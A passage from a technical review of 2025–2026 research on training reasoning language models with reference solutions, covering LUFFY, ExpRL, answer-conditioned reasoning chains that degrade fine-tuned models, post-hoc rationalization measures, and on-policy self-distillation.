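Full expert solutions did badly as targets for fine-tuning in POPE's experiments, but there are other ways to train on them. In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) put one solution by DeepSeek-R1 into each GRPO group, next to seven attempts by the policy. Their method, LUFFY, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, so a solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. The policy imitates DeepSeek-R1 less as it improves, because the advantage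 of DeepSeek-R1's solution falls from 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 when all seven attempts fail to 0.375 when four succeed and zero when all seven succeed.

Because another model wrote the solution, each token should in theory be weighted by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under DeepSeek-R1. Yan and colleagues set the denominator to 1 to avoid computing DeepSeek-R1's probabilities. The weight is then the policy's probability π, which no longer truly corrects for the text's origin. A token to which the policy gives a probability of 1% has a hundredth of the influence it would have in supervised fine-tuning. In their first runs, the policy mostly learned tokens to which it already gave high probability, and its attempts quickly became uniform.

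They fixed this by replacing π with π/(π + 0.1). Differentiating this gives each token's gradient ∇log π the coefficient

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

times the advantage. At π = 1% the coefficient is 0.083, about eight times what it was. It peaks at 0.25 when π = 10%, and falls to 0.09 at π = 90%. The policy now learns most from tokens that it considers possible but unlikely.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the policy's own attempts reached 45.5%, and fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2%. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, LUFFY scored 57.8% and the fine-tuned model 44.8%. Adding a plain supervised term on DeepSeek-R1's text to the reinforcement learning objective, as ExP-GRPO does with self-explanations, gave 40.1% in mathematics. Expert text can help, but the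 result depends heavily on how the training update uses it.

Yan and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of hard problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a reward of zero, while LUFFY's reward rose steadily. But the source of the solutions seems to matter. Qu and colleagues could not get LUFFY to train stably on their own hard problems with human solutions. Human solutions are usually much terser than DeepSeek-R1's, which contain the kind of long reasoning these models produce.

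### Reference solutions as a grading aid

A reference solution can also help without the policy seeing it or learning to write it. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), the policy sees only the question. A judge scores each attempt from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human solution, and the method rescales the score to between 0 and 1. Two failed attempts can then get different rewards if one made more progress, so a group of attempts can provide a training signal even if every answer is wrong.

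One version scores only the complete attempt, while the other scores the attempt after each step and rewards the step by the change in score. For the first step, the published formula oddly subtracts the final score from the first score. If the scores after three steps are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the steps get −0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, so training discourages the first step even though the attempt reached the full score of 1. The step-by-step version still did about as well as the other.

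Xiang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in 64 attempts, with a copy of the same model as judge, and then continued with ordinary GRPO. With the first version of ExpRL, the model's average score on four sets of competition problems rose from 42.5% to 51.9%. With other methods in place of ExpRL in the first stage, it scored 48.8% using a self-teacher that saw the full solutions, 48.2% using GRPO, and 24.7% using supervised fine-tuning on the human solutions. All four runs had the same problems and the same second stage, so this is good evidence that grading was the best use of these solutions for this model.

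The judge needs the right reference solution to score attempts accurately. Xiang and colleagues measured how often it gave high scores to attempts with wrong answers and how often it gave low scores to attempts with correct ones, then averaged the two error rates. In mathematics, the average was 17.8% with the right solution, 39.2% with no solution, and 50.4% with the solution to another problem, which is no better than chance. But a reference solution also contains the final answer, and a program that had only the answer could sort attempts into right and wrong more accurately than the judge. ExpRL needs the full solution to rank failed attempts, and the test doesn't measure how well the judge does that. A judge that saw only the final answer would have been a useful comparison.

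### What each kind of help costs

The table compares these methods with explaining the bare answer. The last column covers problems that the model had failed or almost always failed, and the definitions of failure differ.

| Method | Help given in training | Who must write it | Was the trained text written with help in view? | Result on problems the model had failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
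| Explanations, as in STaR | Final answer | Nobody, if the answer is known | Yes | Fine-tuning on them did not help in Mendes and colleagues' test |
| NuRL | General hint | The model, from the answer | Yes, in seven of eight attempts after a failed group | 70% of training problems had a correct attempt, up from 66% |
| POPE | Opening of a solution | A human expert | For half of the training prompts | Pass@16 of 42.5%, compared with 32.9% for GRPO |
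| PrefixRL | Opening of the model's own rare solution | The model, after heavy sampling | For prompts with an opening | Over three times the accuracy of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning |
| LUFFY | Full solution, added to the group | A stronger model | No, but a stronger model wrote one text in eight | Llama learned where ordinary reinforcement learning earned no reward |
| ExpRL | Full solution, seen only by the judge | A human expert | No | More problems became solvable than under GRPO |

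NuRL, POPE and ExpRL all used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but with different training problems and tests, so their scores don't show which kind of help is best. None of them compared explanations of the bare answer with expert openings or expert-based grading on the same problems. NuRL shows that a bare answer can replace some expert work if the model turns it into a general hint, though the gains were modest. The opening of an expert's solution can supply a method that the model can't work out from the answer. Qu and colleagues expect even an opening to fail when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, and think the model may then have to train directly on the expert's text.

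## February to July 2026: Evidence that answer-conditioned solutions can do harm

Zhou and colleagues compared self-explanations with expert solutions, but not with correct solutions that the same model wrote without seeing the answer. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues made this comparison for supervised fine-tuning. A strong model's accuracy fell by 16 points after training on answer-conditioned chains, all with correct final answers, but did not change after training on answer-blind chains for the same problems.

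### The same problems with and without the answer

Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, both wrote the chains and was trained on them. For each problem, it wrote two chains from the question alone and two from a prompt that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. A program discarded every chain with a wrong final answer, and Lee and colleagues kept the 935 problems for which a chain of each kind remained. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the answer-blind chains and another on the answer-conditioned ones, with identical settings and only the question in the prompt. Each copy was trained on its 935 chains once, in about 20 updates.

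The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind chains | Trained on answer-conditioned chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| 500 MATH problems | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| – level 1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| – level 2 | 98.1 | 84.1 |
| – level 3 | 98.4 | 83.5 |
| – level 4 | 95.6 | 74.2 |
| – level 5 | 89.8 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

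The untrained model scored 95.2% on the MATH problems. The answer-blind copy gained nothing, which is unsurprising because it practised what the model already did. The answer-conditioned copy got worse at every level except the easiest, and lost 14 points even at level 2, where the answer-blind copy made almost no mistakes. Its three runs lost similar amounts overall (15.6, 16.6 and 16.4 points), so chance can't explain the gap.

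The answer-conditioned chains were typically about 5,800 characters shorter, so the model might have learned to reason too briefly. Lee and colleagues tested this by cutting each answer-blind chain to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, keeping the correct answer, and training another copy of the model on the shortened chains. That copy scored 95.0%. Many of the shortened chains must break off in the middle of the derivation, yet training on them did no harm. The damage therefore comes from the content of the answer-conditioned chains.

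### Stating the answer before deriving it

Lee and colleagues measured the answer-first rate, the share of chains in which the correct answer first appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 47.4% for answer-conditioned chains and 26.6% for answer-blind ones. The difference was larger within the first 5% of the reasoning, where 41.9% of answer-conditioned chains and 13.3% of answer-blind chains gave the answer. Answer-blind chains can also state the answer early, presumably because the model solves an easy problem quickly and spends the rest of the chain checking.

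To test whether stating the answer early caused the harm, the researchers split the answer-conditioned chains into 438 that did so and 497 that didn't. A copy trained on the first set scored 64.2%, and a copy trained on the second scored 86.2%. The two sets cover different problems, but this doesn't explain the gap, because copies trained on answer-blind chains for the same two sets of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%.

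They then took each chain that stated the answer early and deleted only the line that first gave it. The median cut was 302 characters, or about 1.4% of the chain. The model trained on the edited chains scored 88.8%, recovering 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost, or 83%. The exact share is uncertain because the loss was somewhat smaller in two further runs with the unedited chains, where the model scored 66.0% and 71.8%.

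This result fits poorly with Lee and colleagues' description of the chains as rationalizations, in the critics' sense of arguments built backward from a conclusion. If the chains were built backward throughout, deleting one line should not have repaired most of the damage. The remaining text was apparently a usable derivation. The harm seems to come more narrowly from teaching the model to state an answer before working it out, which is safe when the answer is in the prompt but requires a guess when the model has only the question.

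### How the habit carries over

None of the trained copies saw answers during the tests, so Lee and colleagues checked how early each one stated its own final answer. The answer-conditioned copy stated it within the first fifth of its reasoning in 48.7% of chains, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy and 38.7% for the untrained model. On the 387 problems that all three solved, the rates were 45.2%, 35.8% and 37.1%.

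These figures somewhat overstate the change, because the answer-conditioned copy wrote chains about 29% longer, so the first fifth of its reasoning covers more text. When the window is a fixed number of characters, the gap on problems of matched difficulty shrinks to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

The answer-conditioned copy also stated its answer early more often when it was wrong, in 74.2% of its wrong chains compared with 44.7% of its correct ones. One would expect this from a model that guesses an answer and then writes reasoning to support it, although hard problems could also cause both early guesses and wrong answers.

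Some of the lost accuracy comes from chains that never finish. The answer-conditioned copy gave no usable answer within 32,768 tokens on 7.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind copy. On problems where both finished, the answer-conditioned copy was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer chains than the answer-blind copy, even though it had trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned to derive an unknown answer. But Qwen3-8B could do this very well before training, so the training must have disrupted that ability.

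### Other models and other tasks

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven more models, each of which wrote its own training chains. The table shows percent accuracy on the 500 MATH problems. The last column shows the increase in the answer-first rate, in percentage points, when the model was given the answer. The "R1-Distill" models are Qwen and Llama models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

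| Model | Untrained | Answer-blind chains | Answer-conditioned chains | Loss | Increase in answer-first rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 | 16.2 | 20.8 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
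| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 | 8.8 | 9.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

The loss correlates strongly with the increase in the answer-first rate (0.96). For four of the models, Lee and colleagues predicted the loss from this increase before they evaluated the trained copies. They predicted 17.4 points for Llama-Nemotron-8B, which lost 17.6, and 24.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 29.8. The measure needs only a sample of chains, so developers could use it to screen a model before any training. However, the correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 0.99. The researchers also excluded a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, because both of its trained copies fell below 5% accuracy and mostly rambled until they ran out of tokens.

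The smallest loss in the table, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is weak evidence that answer-conditioning can be harmless, because that model lost 12 points even when it trained on its own answer-blind chains. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is more informative because it had room to improve. Answer-conditioned chains improved it by 2.8 points, while answer-blind chains improved it by 10.1.

Training on another model's answer-conditioned chains also did harm. Qwen3-8B scored 14.8 points lower when trained on Llama-Nemotron-8B's answer-conditioned chains than when trained on its answer-blind ones, and 10.2 points lower when the chains came from GLM-Z1-9B. Qwen3-1.7B lost 6.9 points on average with chains from Qwen3-8B, but that average is unreliable because the losses in the three runs were 16.8, −0.2 and 4.0 points.

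For programming tasks, the model received a complete reference solution instead of a short answer, and a chain counted as correct if its code passed the tests. Training on 379 answer-conditioned chains lowered the pass rate on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, from 68.3% to 58.8%. Of these chains, 92.1% repeated a fragment of the reference solution word for word, compared with 12.2% of answer-blind chains. On a second set of 164 programming tasks, the pass rate fell by 9.2 points, but the set is small enough that the drop could be due to chance.

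Lee and colleagues found no harm on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, the answer-conditioned copy of Qwen3-8B scored 40.2% and the answer-blind copy 37.6%, a difference within the noise. On 2,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two copies scored 54.0% and 54.8%, respectively. The researchers' explanation is that choosing an option requires little derivation.

Lee and colleagues also tested the way STaR uses answers, adding answer-conditioned chains only for problems the model had failed. These rescued chains made up 45.8% of the training set for Qwen3-8B and lowered its accuracy on the MATH problems from 95.2% to 91.2%. If harm grew in proportion to the share of such chains, the loss would have been about 7 points instead of 4. The researchers think the rescued problems also taught the model something new, which offset part of the damage. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,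 rescued chains made up 27.6% of the set and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points to 90.7%, still 11 points above its score before this training. Harder problems would be a better test of the rescue step, since its purpose is to teach the model what it can't yet do.

Filtering by final answer can't prevent any of this, because every chain in these experiments had passed such a filter. The filter can also discard useful text. *Hint Tuning* (2026) trained a model on 1,000 chains, including ones with wrong answers, and reached 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on the HMMT competition. Training on only the 421 correct chains gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The larger set had more than twice as many chains, which could explain part of the gap. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained models only on a stronger model's chains with wrong answers. This sometimes worked better than training on human solutions, possibly because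 the chains were closer to what the models would write and many of their steps were valid.

### Seeing the answer or arguing toward it

The answer-conditioned prompt contains both the answer and an instruction to argue toward it. To separate the two, Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction.

| Instruction, with the answer visible | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems | Loss compared with answer-blind chains |
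| --- | --- | --- |
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Derive from scratch, and give the answer only at the end | 90.7% | 4.3 |
| Neutral ("final-check") | 93.7% | 1.3 |
| Neutral ("out-of-band") | 94.3% | 0.7 |

Most of the harm therefore comes from asking the model to argue toward the answer. The derive-first instruction removed nearly three quarters of the loss and lowered the answer-first rate from 47.4% to 36.0%. The true loss with the neutral instructions may be closer to 2 points, because those runs used slightly different training software, and one answer-blind run with that software scored 96.2%.

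These instructions may have worked by getting the model to ignore the answer. That does no harm on these 935 problems, because the model had solved every one without it, but an ignored answer wouldn't help with a problem the model can't solve. Lee and colleagues didn't report how often each instruction produces a sound chain on such problems, which anyone who wants to use answers for hard problems would need to know.

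### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested another apparent remedy, forbidding the model to reveal the answer in its reasoning. They found that this can make the reasoning depend more on the answer, even though fewer of the answer's words appear in it. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, was first released in February 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

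Peng and colleagues use very different data from Lee and colleagues. The questions are real requests to chatbots, mostly open-ended, and the "answer" is a complete response that Qwen3-Max wrote and revised several times. The model writes the reasoning that might have led to this response. They measure in three ways how much the reasoning depends on the response.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive vocabulary that the chain repeats. It excludes words that already appear in the question and gives more weight to rare words.

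Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps in predicting the chain. At each token, it compares the model's uncertainty without and with the answer in the prompt:

$$\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c|}\Big[H(c_t\mid q,c_{<t})-H(c_t\mid q,a^*,c_{<t})\Big]$$

H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which is zero when one token has all the probability and higher when the probability is spread over many tokens. To save computing, Peng and colleagues evaluate the difference at only five points in each chain. The measure misses one kind of dependence on the answer. Suppose the model gives the next token a 99% probability of being "4" without the answer, and a 99% probability of being "5" with it. The entropies are equal, so the difference is zero even though the answer changed the prediction. Peng and colleagues also report a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which would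 detect the change.

Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the chain helps in predicting the answer:

$$1-\frac{\log \pi(a^*\mid q,c)}{\log \pi(a^*\mid q)}$$

The score runs from 0, for a chain that doesn't help predict the answer, to 1, for a chain that makes the answer certain. Peng and colleagues treat a high score as a warning that the chain leaks the response. But in mathematics, a sound solution should make the answer nearly certain, and Zhou and colleagues treat this as a positive learning signal. Peng and colleagues' measure makes more sense for open-ended requests, where the same reasoning could lead to many different responses.

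Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking four instructions. The first was neutral, and the second forbade the model to reveal or hint at the solution. The third was a harsher version of the ban that threatened punishment by "the Almighty Ruler". The fourth asked for an outline first. In the table, 0 is the level of chains written without the answer, and 50 is the median of the four methods. The last column gives the share of chains below 50 on both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

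| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

The bans slightly reduced the number of words copied from the answer but raised trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more. They argue that the model has to keep checking its words against the answer to avoid revealing it.

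The evidence that the ban increased dependence on the answer is thin, and much weaker than the evidence that it failed to reduce it. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only 1.6% under the harsher ban, and the share of chains low on both measures rose slightly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence rose by 3% to 4% with the smaller model. When language models graded how much 500 chains seemed to depend on the answer, Claude Opus 4.6 rated dependence slightly higher under the ban and GPT-5.4 rated it slightly lower. An earlier version of the study used another measure in place of trajectory anchoring, which Peng and colleagues dropped partly because the apparent increase didn't hold up when they recalibrated it. They also haven't tested whether the model monitors the answer, though they propose ways to look for this inside the network.

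### Writing an outline first

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), has two stages. The model first writes an outline of about 6 to 12 steps, each with a tag such as PLAN, INFR (infer) or EVAL (check) and a short description of what to do. The description must not contain results, so a step may read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning by following the outline. It is given the answer in both stages, but the outline gives it something other than the answer to follow.

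In a variant called SSR-D, the researchers first fine-tuned a very large Qwen model to write such outlines and reasoning, then used its output to train other models. They trained each model on 100,000 requests. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. ArenaHard contains difficult user requests, and MultiChallenge contains long conversations.

| Reasoning written with | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
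| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral instruction | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| SSR | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Outlines gave the best results on every test, while the bans helped a little on ArenaHard and hurt on long conversations. The drop on AIME from 70.0% to 33.3% looks like the loss that Lee and colleagues found, but it can't be attributed to the answer alone. The training data contained little competition mathematics, and no model in this table trained on answer-blind chains for comparison. The chains in the anchoring tests were only a few hundred tokens long. If the training chains were as short, they could have taught the model to stop reasoning far too soon for an AIME problem.

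A smaller experiment with 16,000 requests did include answer-blind reasoning. On ArenaHard, a model trained on ordinary answer-blind output scored 45.2%, and one trained on answer-conditioned chains with the neutral instruction scored 44.0%. SSR reached 48.2% and SSR-D 55.1%. The four ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model as teacher and judge. For open-ended requests, conditioning on the answer therefore did little harm, and it helped when combined with an outline. SSR-D also used a specially trained teacher, so SSR's 3.0-point lead over answer-blind output is the better estimate of what an outline adds. The published objective for SSR-D also puts the answer in the prompt of the model being trained, although the answer would not be available in a test, so anyone reproducing the method would need to check what that prompt actually contained.

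The results on GPQA-Diamond cast some doubt on Lee and colleagues' explanation of why multiple-choice tests showed no harm. Peng and colleagues measured 58.1% for untrained Qwen3-8B, whereas Lee and colleagues measured 41.9%. The model may have had less chance to reason in Lee and colleagues' version of the test, which would also have made bad reasoning habits less likely to show.

### Instructions that helped

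Two other results seem to conflict with the finding that bans don't work. Lee and colleagues' derive-first instruction, which also told the model to withhold the answer until the end, prevented most of the damage. Lin and colleagues' think-aloud instruction in RAVR also included a ban, and training often became unstable without it.

Both of these instructions also told the model what to do instead. Lee and colleagues asked it to derive the answer from scratch, and Lin and colleagues asked for a "first-encounter, real-time discovery". Peng and colleagues' outline also gave the model a task, whereas their bans only added a prohibition to the neutral prompt. Across the three studies, positive directions worked better than prohibitions alone. This is only a pattern, because none of the groups took an instruction that combined a ban with positive directions and tested each part separately. When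 Lin and colleagues removed the think-aloud instruction, they removed both parts together.

RAVR's KL term and its practice on the question alone are also safeguards. Lin and colleagues observed that the divergence between what the model wrote with and without the answer fluctuated early in training, then gradually fell. Nobody has measured the answer-first rate or trajectory anchoring of RAVR's explanations, so we don't know how much each safeguard contributes.

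### Why ExPO could gain where fine-tuning lost

ExPO raised scores with self-explanations, by a wide margin on the hardest problems. This doesn't directly contradict the loss that Lee and colleagues found, because the two groups used different baselines. Zhou and colleagues showed that self-explanations beat expert solutions and plain GRPO, while Lee and colleagues showed that they lose to the model's own correct answer-blind chains. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the solutions supplied with the training corpus, it scored 90.8%, far above the 78.9% from self-explanations. The comparison is loose because that corpus covers several subjects, but the result is the opposite of ExPO's.

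One possible explanation is the models' starting ability. Qwen3-8B solved 95% of the MATH problems before training and could hardly improve. In ExPO's experiments, small models got very few of the hardest problems right. Lee and colleagues' results partly test this explanation. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 79.6% and gained from answer-conditioned chains, while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B started at 88.2% and lost 4.8 points. But none of their models started near zero, where there are almost no correct answer-blind chains to train on and a flawed explanation may be the best text available. The main experiment couldn't show such a benefit, because it used only problems the model had already solved unaided.

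The kind of model may matter too. All eight of Lee and colleagues' models write long reasoning in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. Announcing the answer at the start could disrupt this search. The instruction-tuned models in ExPO's experiments write short, direct solutions, so they have less search to disrupt. This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither group trained the other's kind of model.

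The training methods also differ. Lee and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and every chain in the main experiment was answer-conditioned. ExP-GRPO adds a small self-explanation term to reinforcement learning. If the policy learns to guess early and the guesses are wrong, those attempts earn no reward, and GRPO makes them less likely whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. A small amount of guided text can be enough to start learning. In the simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*, the policy accepted an average of only 7.4 guided solutions per run and still reached 99.5% on hard problems, where plain GRPO stayed at zero. But the same few difficult decisions recurred across those problems, so each guided solution was unusually useful.

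Two results give this explanation some indirect support. ExPO did worse with a much larger weight on self-explanations, and fine-tuning alone didn't help in Mendes and colleagues' test. A direct test would be to apply reinforcement learning to Lee and colleagues' damaged model and see whether it recovers, but they don't report trying this.

The prompt's wording is the only one of these differences that anyone has tested on its own, and in Qwen3-8B changing it cut the loss from 16.2 points to about 1. ExPO's prompt could cause a loss anywhere in that range. In the problem about red and black cards, the self-explanation counts the red sides before it arrives at 4/5, so it doesn't give the answer first, which was the fault that caused most of the harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment. This is only one example, but anyone could compute the answer-first rate for all the self-explanations that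 Zhou and colleagues released.

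## 2026: The model that sees the answer as a token-by-token teacher

Lee and colleagues traced most of the harm from answer-conditioned chains to lines that only a writer who knew the answer would produce. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which keeps such lines out of the training text by having the model in training write the whole chain from the question alone. A copy of the model with the reference solution in its prompt then computes next-token probabilities at every position in the chain, and training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.

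### How the correction works

The model in training, π, is the student, and the copy, π_T, is the self-teacher. The teacher keeps the student's starting weights throughout training. Let z be the reference solution to question q.

1. The student writes a response y, seeing only the question.
2. The teacher's prompt contains q, z and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student's response follows, and the teacher gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. It writes nothing itself.
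3. Training reduces the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, changing only the student:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,z,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

In the earlier problem, a shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. Suppose the student has written "The two changes" and has only two options for the next word.

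| | "cancel" | "multiply" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Teacher | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The divergence is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.90) + 0.75 × log(0.75/0.10), or about 1.19 nats. Its gradient with respect to a word's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which is 0.65 for "cancel" and −0.65 for "multiply". A gradient descent step of size 1 on the logits raises the student's probability of "multiply" from 10% to 29%.

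The student gets this correction even if it wrote "cancel" and failed. Eight such failures would give it no training signal under GRPO, and STaR's filter would discard them. The student also writes the text itself, and only the correction depends on the solution, so the text can't refer to an answer the student never had.

The teacher in this example matches the exact posterior if the student succeeds 2% of the time after "cancel" and 54% of the time after "multiply". In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Tan and Hong (2026) proved that moving next-token probabilities part of the way toward such a posterior can't lower the chance of success from that point. The gain is proportional to the variance of the success probability divided by its mean, as it was for whole chains.

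A prompted teacher can differ from the posterior here too, because it predicts what a writer who still has the solution would put next.

### The original results

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with 12 attempts per problem.

| | Starting model | SFT on the reference solutions | GRPO, best | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best |
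| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The "best" columns use the highest score during training for each benchmark, which makes both methods look better. After 100 steps, OPSD had clearly improved only the smallest model. But it used far less text than GRPO, with one response of up to 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight of up to 16,000. It saved less computing than that difference suggests. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review by Robert and Qader (2026), cites a comparison at an equal budget in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2.

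Two details of the setup became central to later work. Qwen3 can reason at length in a separate block before answering (thinking mode) or respond directly (direct mode). Zhao and colleagues had the student write in direct mode, gave the teacher a thinking-mode prompt, and tested the student in thinking mode. They also found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones, so they capped how much any one vocabulary item could add to the divergence. Without the cap, the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse during training.

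Within days of OPSD, Hübotter and colleagues published a similar method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). As Robert and Qader describe it, the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. If the student's program crashes, for example, the error message goes into the teacher's prompt, and the teacher's probabilities for the same program show which tokens to change. SDPO's teacher also changes gradually during training. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, compared SDPO's training records in chemistry with their own runs in mathematics, where the teacher saw a correct solution. Responses became shorter in both subjects, but scores rose quickly in chemistry and fell in mathematics.

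### Shorter chains and fewer doubts

Kim and colleagues suspected that the student was expressing doubt less often. They took 100 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved in one to four of eight attempts, varied the contents of its prompt, and counted how often its responses used ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| In the prompt besides the question | Accuracy | Average tokens | Doubt words per response |
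| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its private reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model wrote earlier from the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its private reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in doubt words comes from the shorter responses, but their rate per thousand tokens also fell by two thirds, from 14 to 4.7.

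SDPO with the full solution then cut this model's AIME 2024 score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the private reasoning from the teacher's solution made the drop smaller. Fine-tuning directly on solution-guided chains hurt performance even more, as Lee and colleagues' results would suggest. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that four models all got worse on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 800 of their own chains, written with expressions of doubt suppressed. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 50% to 30% (15 problems to 9).

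A teacher prompted with a correct solution could discourage useful doubt because its probabilities can differ from the exact posterior. Suppose the student has just taken a questionable step. It writes "Wait" 20% of the time and then succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 30% if it carries on. The exact posterior raises the probability of "Wait" to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. But a writer who already has the solution has little reason to stop and reconsider, so a prompted teacher might give "Wait" only 5%. The student would then learn to write "Wait" less often, even though doing so doubles its chance of success.

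Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found this kind of reversal in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*. The teacher's signal encouraged the student's words of reconsideration, but discouraged them once the teacher was given the solution. They also counted "forks", positions where the teacher gives every token a probability below 25%. In thinking-mode responses by Qwen3-4B, giving the teacher the full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. In responses by an instruction-tuned version, which doesn't use thinking mode, the share stayed near 6%. The solution therefore removes much more of the teacher's uncertainty about long exploratory reasoning than about direct answers.

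### Harm to thinking models

OPSD lowered the average competition score of each of the five thinking models that Kaur and colleagues trained on mathematics. The largest drop was from 37.2% to 30.8%, for Qwen3-1.7B, and the smallest was from 61.2% to 60.4%, for a model in the open OLMo family. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models scored as well as before training or better. With a limit of about 38,000 tokens, they wrote roughly a fifth less than the untrained models and no longer benefited from the higher limit.

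The training responses stopped at 4,096 tokens, which might have taught the models to neglect longer reasoning. This is probably not the whole cause, because in a control with the same limit, Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when the larger Qwen3-8B taught it from the question alone, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher also saw the solution.

The evidence that OPSD helps instruction-tuned models is much weaker. After training on number puzzles, two instruction-tuned models gained only 0.6 points each in average accuracy. Of the two corresponding thinking models, one lost 1.1 points and the other gained 1.6. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later reported in *VASPO* that OPSD lowered the average scores of two instruction-tuned models from the same Qwen and OLMo families.

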